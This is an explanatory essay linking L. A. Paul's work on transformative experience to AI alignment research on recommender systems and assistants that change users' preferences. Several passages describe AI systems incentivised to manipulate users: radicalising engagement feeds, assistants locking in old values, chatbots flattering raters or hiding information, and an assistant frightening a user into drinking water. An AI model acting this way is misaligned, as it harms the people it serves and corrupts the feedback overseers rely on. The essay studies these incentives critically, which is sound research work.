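# L. A. Paul's transformative experience and AI alignment with changing human values

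## Paul's argument about choices that change the chooser

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on what people want, or on what is good for them. Its methods need a stand-in for what a person wants, usually a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Developers train the system to maximise the score, but they seldom write the rule by hand. In learning from human feedback, they fit it to people's ratings or comparisons of a system's outputs. Companies that run recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees next, rely mostly on evidence that is easier to collect, such as clicks and viewing time. All of this evidence comes from people at a particular moment, and people change. Someone who spends a year watching videos about marathon running may end up caring about quite different things, partly because of the videos. It is then unclear whether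 the system should serve what the user wanted at the start or what they want now.

Researchers who work on that question often cite L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about personal choices, such as whether to have a child, where going through with one changes what the person cares about.

### Becoming a vampire, having a child

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul (2014) imagines a person with one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. It brings immortality, great strength and new senses, but a vampire must avoid sunlight and drink blood (from cows and chickens, in the modern version). The person's friends have all become vampires and love it, and they say no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because it reflects the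 preferences they now have as vampires.

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) distinguishes two changes that the person who accepts undergoes. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something they could not learn without having it, above all what it is like. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or values. A transformative experience in the strict sense does both, and a transformative choice is a choice about whether to have one. In Paul's central cases, the two changes are connected because finding out what something is like gives a person new things to care about.

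Paul models the epistemic half of her argument on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a person without children is in the same position as Mary before she left the room. Looking after a niece teaches someone how to hold a baby, but not what it is like to have a child of their own, much of which depends on an attachment to a particular child who does not exist yet. Parenthood also changes many people's priorities. Paul allows that some parents keep the values they had, but holds that nobody can tell in advance whether they will be among them.

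Either kind of change can occur without the other. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, teaches the eater something no description could, but it changes almost no one's values. A story by Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, illustrates the reverse. A young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family will one day inherit a fortune, and expects that wealth may cause him to lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Coming from such a family, he may already know what being rich is like, but he fears that his values will change.

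### The argument step by step

Paul starts from the textbook picture of rational choice. For each act *A*, a person considers the ways *S* the world might turn out, and computes

expected utility of *A* = sum over all *S* of [ probability of *S* if *A* × utility of (*A* and *S*) ]

The person then picks the act with the highest total. Real people only approximate this, and Paul is happy with approximations. The argument then runs:

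1. A rational chooser weighs the possible outcomes of each act by their probability and by their value to the chooser.
2. In intimate choices such as parenthood, much of that value depends on what living through the outcome would be like. Paul calls this part subjective value.
3. Nobody can know what an epistemically transformative outcome is like before having it, so the chooser has no rational way to fill in its utility.
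4. Where the experience is also personally transformative, it alters the preferences that do the weighing.
5. So nobody can rationally make such a choice in the ordinary way, by imagining each future and taking the one that looks better.

The second step needs some defence, since a prospective parent can know plenty about how a child would affect their money, sleep and career. Paul answers that the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it would outweigh everything the person does know.

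In the third step, Paul means that the chooser has no utility to assign to the outcome, not just an imprecise one. Economists and philosophers have rules for choosing under ignorance, such as maximin, which selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner who has eaten good and bad versions of both steak and seafood can use it to order the steak over an odd-sounding seafood dish in an unfamiliar restaurant. Maximin doesn't need probabilities, but it does need utilities, and someone who has never tasted Vegemite has none to assign. Splitting the outcome into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" does not help, on Paul's view, because the newcomer still cannot tell how intense either would be. This hardly matters for Vegemite, which one can just try, but it matters when the choice is permanent and will change the person who makes it.

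The fourth step raises a difficulty that would remain even if the utilities were known. In a talk published by Edge.org, Paul describes someone who is happily child-free and gives parenthood a low value. Suppose all the research shows that this person would give parenthood a very high value after becoming a parent. Maximising utility then seems to require giving up the present self for the future one. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) argues that choosing changes what is right for a person to choose, and that the usual advice to go by what one cares about most does not specify whether the present or the future self's concerns count.

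### What follows for decision theory

Paul argues that a person cannot rationally choose to have a child, or choose not to, *on the basis of* what they think parenthood would be like for them. People have also had children because they needed an heir or help on the farm, and the argument doesn't rule out such reasons. Similarly, a traveller could rationally try Vegemite for the first time in return for a large enough cash reward. Readers have often taken Paul's claim to be broader, and some of the wording encourages that reading. At one point, the 2015 article suggests that ordinary rationality arguably permits neither choice, but in context the objection is only to choosing based on what parenthood would be like.

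Richard Pettigrew argues in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that Paul's argument challenges one conception of decision theory rather than the whole theory. He distinguishes two conceptions. On the first, there are only preferences. A utility function is a mathematical summary of a consistent set of preferences, and a person who prefers having a child does not need to calculate anything further. On the second, utilities and degrees of belief are real mental states that a person consults while deliberating. Pettigrew thinks Paul's challenge applies only to the second, and Villiger (2024) agrees in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate. Paul explicitly assumes the second conception and grants that many decision theorists use their models to evaluate choices rather than to guide deliberation.

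Edna Ullmann-Margalit had gone further in 2006, when she wrote about "big decisions" that change a person's core desires and cannot be undone, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the British throne for the woman he loved. According to Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she reasoned that because such a decision changes the preferences that would justify it, the person has no stable utility function, and decision theory cannot explain how the choice could be rational. She advised people to settle for being reasonable by making the change more gradual and easier to reverse. A couple might live together before they marry, for example. Paul adds that the person does not know what the new life will be like, but she is more hopeful than Ullmann-Margalit that the choice can still be rational.

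### Can other people's reports fill the gap?

Most critics have disputed the third step. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that it confuses knowing what an experience is like with knowing how good it is. Two people can get the same taste from sugar and value it differently. People can also judge the value of things they have never felt. Someone who has never been tortured can rationally refuse an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it. Their main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. It would be rational for Mary to walk in, though she has no idea what she will find. When reports are evenly split, as they might be over the taste of durian, she can give each verdict a probability of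 one half and decide according to her attitude to risk.

Paul has conceded much of this. Dougherty and colleagues report that she agreed, in correspondence, that relying on testimony is rational in both of those cases, and by 2019 she wrote that expert advice solves the "value gap", though it doesn't convey what the option is like. So the third step is false as a general claim. She still objects that the evidence for real choices is thin and mixed. In the studies she cites on parenthood, parents with children at home tend to report lower life satisfaction, and no group of parents reports better emotional well-being than non-parents, even when parents are grouped by factors such as income or marital status. Other work found that fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not. A particular person can't work out from these findings which sort of parent they would be. But Dougherty and colleagues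 reply that poor evidence is an old problem for decision theory and would be just as troublesome for choices about familiar experiences.

Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. People may forecast both badly, but the finding counts against the idea that imagination works well for other choices and fails for transformative ones.

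Pettigrew shows how to use other people's reports in the calculation. Suppose a coin toss will win someone Vegemite toast on heads and cost them £1 on tails, and they don't know the utility of "bet and heads". Pettigrew treats this as uncertainty about which state of the world they are in. The person replaces the single state "heads" with "heads, and I would give the toast a utility of 5", "heads, and I would give it −3", and so on. Each of these has a known utility because the description includes it. The person then needs a probability for each, which is an ordinary empirical matter. If 70 per cent of a large, relevant sample place a high value on being a parent and 30 per cent a low one, someone with no other evidence can adopt those proportions as probabilities. If, purely for illustration, the high value is 10, the low one −5 and the value of childlessness 0, the expected utility of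 parenthood is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

Paul's objection to this method is that the resulting choice would not be authentic. In the 2014 book, in a passage Pettigrew quotes, she says that people want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", after assessing their preferences from their own point of view. In an example from the 2015 article, Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but has one anyway because the statistics favour it. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues do not, because on their reading Anne has learned something about what would satisfy her own preferences and has changed her mind. Pettigrew similarly argues that a person who consults a survey is using other people to find out about themselves. Such a person would discard the survey on learning that the respondents had quite different tastes from their own in everything else,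 whereas someone who was merely deferring to the majority would not.

The critics have the stronger argument here, because acting on one's own preferences does not require finding out about them by imagination alone. But Paul has another reply that does not depend on the chooser's ignorance. Paul observes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very happy afterwards. Experts could confidently predict that the next patient would be happy too, but this would be no reason to have the operation. If the experience itself causes a person to approve of the change, that approval gives them no independent check on whether the change was good for them. Pettigrew's method for unknown utilities does not cover this case. He treats changing preferences separately, by giving weights to a person's past, present and future selves.

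### Revelation and aspiration

Paul proposes that a person facing a transformative choice should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it. Paul calls this discovery revelation, and holds that it has value whether the life turns out pleasant or painful. Someone who wants the discovery can choose it rationally, because the choice satisfies a preference they have now, and authentically, because they are not pretending to know how things will go. Paul thinks refusing can be just as rational. A person may decline parenthood to remain who they are, even if they would have been happier as a parent, and telling them they have failed to see what is best for them is paternalistic.

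Few philosophers have accepted the proposal. Villiger argues that if the value of revelation lies in living through the discovery, it is as unknown beforehand as the rest of the experience. If it lies elsewhere, say in having a wider range of experiences, it is one more known consideration, and by Paul's own argument the unknown part could outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a moral worry that a parent who has a child for the sake of self-discovery has failed to consider the child. The proposal also gives little help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as college and the army, since either would bring a revelation.

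Agnes Callard makes that last complaint in her book *Aspiration* (2018). In her alternative account, most deep changes do not depend on a single moment. Someone who wants to appreciate wine starts with only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate, and gradually understands it better by tasting, reading and listening to people who know more. Callard calls this person's initial reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and aimed at a value the person cannot yet fully see. Such a person acts rationally throughout without having to compare their new self with the old one. Parenthood fits this pattern better than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking about it and learning from other parents before they decide. The account relies on the person trying to acquire the new values, so it offers no similar defence of a change that someone neither sought nor noticed.

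## How work on recommender systems and AI assistants uses Paul

Critics of social media worry most about changes that people neither seek nor notice. Paul discussed these changes with two such critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021). The episode applies the vampire question to social media: should people decide how to engage with a platform by the preferences they have now, or by the ones they will have as users? The Center's notes on the episode list becoming a TikTok influencer as a transformative experience, along with parenthood, war and bereavement. They also point to a problem with informed consent, since a product that alters people's preferences leaves them little basis for deciding whether to use it. The notes include two remedies from other thinkers. One is to choose whatever lets "the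 game" continue and the other is to choose the path that takes more interests into account, but neither determines which of a particular person's preferences should count.

Signing up for an app is only loosely comparable to becoming a vampire. Becoming a vampire is momentous and permanent, whereas people can sign up for an app in a minute and usually delete it later. They can also try it first, as they can Vegemite, so Paul's point that people can't know what an experience is like before having it has less force. The conflict between earlier and later preferences remains, because someone who has spent two years on a platform may judge it by tastes that the platform gave them.

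Paul has also commented on AI alignment. *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, a 2022 forum post, transcribes a question she put to the writer Brian Christian after a talk at Yale. Christian had described an experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips and picked the one where a simulated robot came closer to a backflip. Paul pointed out that the raters already knew what a backflip was. She was more worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, which might invalidate the "better than" judgments a system had learned from. When Christian brought up models that track their own uncertainty, she replied that being unsure whether A, B or C will happen is different from meeting something one can't classify. That distinction is close to the epistemic half of her argument about transformative experience, but it doesn't concern AI systems that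 change what their users want. A search found no later remarks by Paul on that subject.

### Recommenders and preferences about preferences

Other researchers have made the connection. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, explain why a recommender can gain by changing its users. A system that maximises engagement can raise its score by learning what people like or by making them more predictable. Suppose someone clicks on four in ten political videos, but would click on eight in ten after a month of increasingly angry ones. A system scored on clicks over a year gets more of them by supplying the angry videos, even if the user dislikes them at first. This can happen without any engineer intending it. Because the system keeps retraining on recent behaviour, it is hard to tell whether it has learned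 about its users, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. The demonstrations that Ashton and Franklin cite are simulations, so they show that the incentive can work this way, but not how often it does on real platforms.

Computer scientists had already proposed ways to weaken the incentive. A recommender could serve the preferences a user would have had without ever using it, or it could pay a penalty for causing changes unlike those that random recommendations would cause. Ashton and Franklin object that these rules ignore whether the user welcomes the change. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender may be delighted. To separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, they argue, a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. These combine with ordinary likes and dislikes in four ways:

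| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a guilty hatred. A click may show whether someone likes a video, but it doesn't show whether they want to like it.

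People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender could fail this person by deepening the dislike, or by never suggesting mushroom recipes because their history predicts that they would skip them. People care about how their preferences form, too. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these "preference-change preferences". Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by studying it, but object if an advertiser gave them the same taste without their knowledge. Franklin and colleagues do not cite Paul. They sensibly caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

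Ashton and Franklin's practical proposal is preference-change consent. A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone would ask before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that a person who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say that they were an anomaly. Asking for consent requires forecasts that would be hard to make for a single video, since the marathon enthusiast's new priorities might come from hundreds of videos that each had little effect. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might first change users' meta-preferences, or what they want to want, and then obtain their genuine consent to the rest. They leave open how easy this would be.

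Ashton and Franklin cite Paul when they discuss meta-preferences. They write that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, and that some people have called changes in meta-preferences "transformative experiences". A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness can change that wish too. Paul defines a personally transformative experience differently, since the core preferences that change need not be about other preferences. A new parent might come to care about a child more than about work, having always wanted to be that sort of person. Their core values would have changed while their meta-preferences stayed the same. Ashton and Franklin also leave out the epistemic half of Paul's concept.

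The citation creates a difficulty for their proposal even on their own definition. Meta-preferences can help a recommender judge a change only if they stay the same during it. If a transformative experience is one that alters meta-preferences, the standard for judging the change also changes in exactly the cases that interest Paul. The proposal is more useful for cases such as guilty pleasures and mushrooms.

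*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Paul more accurately, once on people who change their values by adopting a new way of life and once on the difficulty of weighting a person's past, present and future selves. It concludes that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching any one set of preferences. It describes a good assistant as one that doesn't pretend to know which option is better when the choice is hard, and that lets the user's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. This fits Paul's cases well, but someone still has to decide which influences count as manipulation, and the paper leaves such standards for society to settle.

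Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address much the same problem without citing Paul. They take the term "meta-preferences" from Franklin and colleagues but use it for limits on how a system may change a person, such as a cap on how far and how fast it may shift their preferences. Another limit requires the person to endorse what happened when they look back at the end. Paul's happy lobotomy patient would meet that requirement, so ruling out such cases depends mostly on the cap, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify its size.

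### An assistant that holds on to a user's past

A recommender that chases clicks may push people somewhere new. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July paper from Google DeepMind, examine the opposite danger, in which a personal assistant keeps drawing people back towards what they used to value. Their term for this is value lock-in. In their model, *V* stands for a user's values and *M* for the assistant's model of those values. At each step:

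new *M* = (1 − λ)*M* + λ*V*

new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*)

The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its model, and α sets how strongly it pulls the user towards that model. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but concede that this usage may not be standard. "Influence" would be clearer, since an assistant could serve someone's values faithfully while barely affecting them.

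In a simple case with one value and no other forces, an experience moves the user's value *V* from 0 to 1 while the assistant's model *M* is still 0. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, *V* falls to 0.8 after one step and 0.66 after two, while *M* rises to 0.1 and then 0.17. The sum λ*V* + α*M* stays constant, so both converge to λ/(λ + α), which is one third, and the assistant undoes two thirds of the change. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.8, they converge to 0.8.

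The full model adds random exploration, the influence of friends, and learning from society. Learning pulls *V* towards *E*, the set of values that best suits current social conditions. This makes a large difference to the example. If *E* stays still and friends have no effect, the user reaches it eventually, and the assistant only delays them. If *E* keeps moving, the user trails behind it by

distance *E* moves per step × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

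where *w* is the strength of learning. At the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 steps' worth of movement behind. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20.

The simulations used 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with 60 dimensions of value. By default, they ran for 10,000 steps while *E* drifted by 0.002 per step. As α rose, users fell further behind *E* and ended with lower utility, measured by closeness to *E*. When *E* suddenly jumped by 0.8, the population took longer to regain 90 per cent of its earlier utility if α was larger. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, but faster learning by the assistant removed much of the delay.

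In a shorter run of 150 steps, *E* jumped by 1.5 at step 30. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 stayed far from *E* and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that the effects of any single shock die away in their basic model. At the default learning rates and without drift, their equations imply that a little over a third of the displacement would remain at step 150 for α = 0.5, compared with about 6 per cent for α = 0.1. The model therefore predicts a long delay after a single shock, not a permanent trap, though the delay could last much of a person's life.

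Two extensions make lock-in a problem for a whole population. In the first, social norms partly follow what people already value, so assistants that slow changes in individuals' values also slow changes in norms, an effect the paper calls "double stagnation". If the feedback from values to norms is as strong as individual learning and λ = 0.1, then at α = 0 norms change half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone, at α = 0.1 a third as fast, and at α = 0.4 a sixth as fast.

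The second extension gives every assistant a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. For example, two communities with no contact might be best served by values of +1 and −1, while the developer's value is 0. If each assistant weights the developer's value and its user's values equally, then under the default settings both communities end up halfway between their best value and 0. The pull toward 0 never fades because the developer's value never changes. The model's clearest case of permanent lock-in therefore comes from the values that assistants share, not from how closely each one fits its user.

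The experiments on AI influence that Tomašev and colleagues cite do not establish how large α is for real people. By their summary, Jakesch and colleagues found in a randomised experiment that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. Costello and colleagues used short AI dialogues to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

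These outcomes are opinions and factual beliefs rather than core values. A person can give up a conspiracy theory and still care about the same things. The experiments show AI systems persuading people to adopt new views, while α pulls people back towards their old ones. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, comes closer to supporting the model. The paper cites some of this research, but says only that sycophancy probably reinforces the opinions people express.

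### Whether Paul supplies a case against freezing values

Tomašev and colleagues say that the moral case against freezing preferences is "independently established in the philosophy of preference change". They cite Paul first, and infer that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow. But Paul does not make that moral case. Scott Douglas Jacobsen, introducing an interview with her, reports her view that transformation is not inherently good or bad. She values revelation but also thinks people can rationally refuse it. Parfit's young Russian socialist, who fears losing his ideals as he ages, might well ask for an assistant with a high α.

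Paul's argument gives some support to a narrower complaint. If a person's present values have no automatic authority over their later ones, an assistant that quietly keeps someone's values from changing has settled an open question for them. The same complaint applies to an assistant that quietly changes people's values.

The model also removes what makes Paul's cases hard. It can treat a user's old values as out of date because it scores them against *E*. Paul's prospective parent has no *E* to consult, only two sets of values that may conflict. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes social change goes in the right direction, and that attachment to older values could protect people when a society turns against human rights. Their theorem that a stronger pull always lowers utility when *E* drifts steadily also depends on that assumption. They cite Pettigrew's weighting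 of selves and interpret the theorem as a consequence of giving no weight to a person's future selves, but *E* doesn't represent the values of any of the person's selves.

They also say that transformative experiences are "mostly epistemically inaccessible to AI assistants". Paul's point was about people who have to imagine an experience they haven't had, but an assistant can help a prospective parent without imagining parenthood. It would need to estimate how the person's values are likely to change and how they would judge their life afterwards, and other parents' reports are evidence about both. Paul objects that such reports reveal little about any particular person, but an assistant with years of one user's conversations might have better evidence than most advisers. The equations also don't depend on inaccessibility. *M* lags behind *V* because the assistant updates slowly, and it would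 lag just as far after a change everyone expected.

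## A formal model of preferences that an AI system can change

Tomašev and colleagues could treat a user's old values as out of date because their model includes *E*, an outside standard. The model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) has no outside standard, only the evaluations that a person would make in different frames of mind. The question is what an AI system should aim for when those evaluations disagree.

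The model starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. Using a single, fixed reward function assumes that preferences are static.

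Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state covers anything in a person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The probabilities of what happens next take the form

*T*(next *s*, next θ | *s*, θ, *a*)

so an action can change the world and also change the person who is judging it. Every reward function can score every move, including moves that happen while the person is in some other state. Someone sober can have a firm view about what should happen when they are drunk.

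A policy is optimal for θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. If one policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the system should presumably follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

They define influence by comparison with inaction. If the system always did nothing, the person's cognitive state would still change. A policy influences the person if it gives a different probability distribution over sequences of θ than inaction would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive without representing anyone's preferences. It also requires a "do nothing" action, which is awkward for a recommender that has to show people something. Researchers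 have used a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations or no platform as the neutral baseline.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
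|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | +10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he became a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, using his preferences at the time. The first exposure scores −100 because natural Bob is judging it, and each later one scores +100. Constant exposure therefore totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, while doing nothing totals 10, 20 and 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes.

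Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions and a predictable, irreversible switch between them. If the person's highest possible long-run average score is greater after the switch than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. However much the person dislikes the change at first, the higher scores will outweigh that dislike over enough later steps.

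Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention now but loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted recommender will use it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. It also isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might simply pick the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, but if the company keeps retraining it on the results, its behaviour can approach that of a system that plans the whole session.

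Defending the sum of momentary scores on the ground that Bob ends up happier assumes that different selves score on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and in their altered state gives inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction in both states, so it is hard to see how influencing them serves anybody. The system still does so because the altered state produces higher scores. Over three steps it can earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving the person alone.

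Scoring every step by Bob's initial state removes one danger, since the system gains nothing by making him easier to please. It leaves him alone if he starts out natural and keeps showing him the content if he starts out as a believer. But if the believer returns to his natural state by chance and wants the system to stop, it shows him more and makes him a believer again, because only his initial evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, since the believer will say that he wants to stay as he is. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant holds people back partly because it is slow to learn that they have changed. Here the system would change Bob back even if it detected that he had changed.

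The same objective can also push people away from their initial state. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that scores everything by this ambition will get him to write poetry and keep him writing it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life −10 at every step.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

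Once someone has decided how to combine the reward functions, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, provided that the state includes the person's history. Familiar training methods can then handle most of the options. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing people into selves that give higher scores |
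| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Rewards any influence that the last self approves of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks people in, or makes their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have had without the system | Can't aim to improve on natural development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
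| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with the future ignored | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen self | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | That of every reachable self, compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Developers already use something like several of these objectives, mostly without intending to. Recommenders that learn by maximising clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning from human feedback, as companies apply it to chatbots, resembles final reward, because the rater reads the whole response before judging it. A chatbot can then earn more reward by flattering the rater or hiding information. If each response is treated as a single step, however, the same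 training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that these matches are loose and rest on idealised assumptions, such as the system's ability to infer the cognitive state of whoever gives feedback. Raters are also often third parties, which gives the system a direct incentive to influence them and not the user.

Carroll and colleagues use the examples only to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real people. A second story with the same numbers as Bob's gives a stronger reason to doubt that a better formula will be found. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. When tired, she scores a nudge −100 and inaction +10. When energised, she scores a nudge +100 and inaction −100. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. No rule that uses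 only the numbers can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

Carroll and colleagues grant that the description is incomplete and that a fuller one would record why conspiracy content is worse than exercise, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the morally relevant facts as rewards. A designer could still handle Bob and Diana separately. Separating such cases is much harder for a social media feed, which affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

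### Changes that every self accepts

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without having to say which influence is good. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every reachable θ,

expected total under the policy, scored by *R*<sub>θ</sub> ≥ expected total under inaction, scored by *R*<sub>θ</sub>

Inaction always passes this test, so ParetoUD adds a second condition. The system must choose a policy that passes, but not one that another passing policy would improve on for some self without making things worse for any other. Neither condition requires comparing one self's scores with another's. The test generalises one that Pettigrew proposed for nudges.

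The test works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. The test therefore allows the system to encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which one.

Usually, one of the person's selves prefers inaction. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30 and a single exposure to the content at −80, so the system can never show it to him. Tired Diana blocks every nudge in the same way. In four of the five examples the paper tabulates, ParetoUD selects only the inaction baseline. When no other policy passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

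In the fifth example, the test seems too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. An assistant can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration, and ParetoUD selects a policy that does so. No version of Charlie rates this policy below being left alone, although his score for his situation falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The test compares outcomes and does not penalize frightening people into them unless the people themselves mind.

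The test also depends on which selves are reachable, meaning that some policy of the system could produce them. A more persuasive system could produce stranger versions of Bob, so more of them would have a veto. The test blocks the lobotomy in Paul's example, assuming the patient would object beforehand. But it would also stop an assistant from encouraging a happily child-free person to become a parent, however glad they would later be.

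### What the paper takes from Paul

Carroll and colleagues cite Paul's 2014 book in two appendices. In the first, they doubt that a person has one "true reward function" that could settle how to weigh their different selves, and they list Paul among the philosophers whose work supports this doubt. The citation is fair, because Paul questions whether the present or the future self's concerns should count. However, she writes about people making their own choices and doesn't discuss what a third party should maximise on their behalf.

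The second citation is less accurate. In a survey of related philosophy, Carroll and colleagues write that Paul and Callard "argue that there is no rational basis" for decisions that change the self. That is closer to Ullmann-Margalit's position. In *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?* (2012), Paul wrote that decision theory "has the resources to handle the problem" if people change how they make the decision. Two years later, in the book, she proposed that they do this by choosing for the sake of revelation.

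Some of Paul's more popular writing does lend itself to the stronger reading. In a blog post quoted in Public Radio East's *Is Having a Child a Rational Decision?* (2013), she and the sociologist Kieran Healy called having a child "a leap of faith" and said that people who are happy with their choice should be thankful for their luck.

Callard's account of aspiration contradicts the description, because it defends such changes as rational. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that nobody can work out an aspirant's reasons by extrapolating from their current desires, because learning to value something new is more than satisfying the values one already has. If she is right, an assistant that scores everything by a person's initial reward function will miss the reasons of anyone who is trying to change.

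The misreading doesn't affect Carroll and colleagues' results, which don't rely on Paul. A bigger difference from Paul's account is that every reward function in the model must assign a number to every outcome, so a childless user's reward function includes a score for being a parent. On Paul's account, the user has no such score. A technique for learning reward functions would produce one anyway, perhaps from the user's guesses, and the model would treat it like any other number. Paul hasn't made this objection herself, but it can be inferred from her argument.

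Paul's argument matters more for some objectives than for others. Initial reward and ParetoUD both rely on people's evaluations of lives they haven't lived, so a childless user might veto help with adopting a child because of a meaningless number. Real-time reward and final reward mostly use people's evaluations of what they are living through or have already lived through, but these two objectives also give an AI system the strongest incentives to manipulate people.

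Carroll and colleagues have a partial reply. They assume throughout that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, and they argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion. If the selves still conflict when the system knows everything about their stated preferences, ignorance is not the source of the problem. So the model captures the half of Paul's argument about changing preferences, and its main result does not depend on the half about ignorance.

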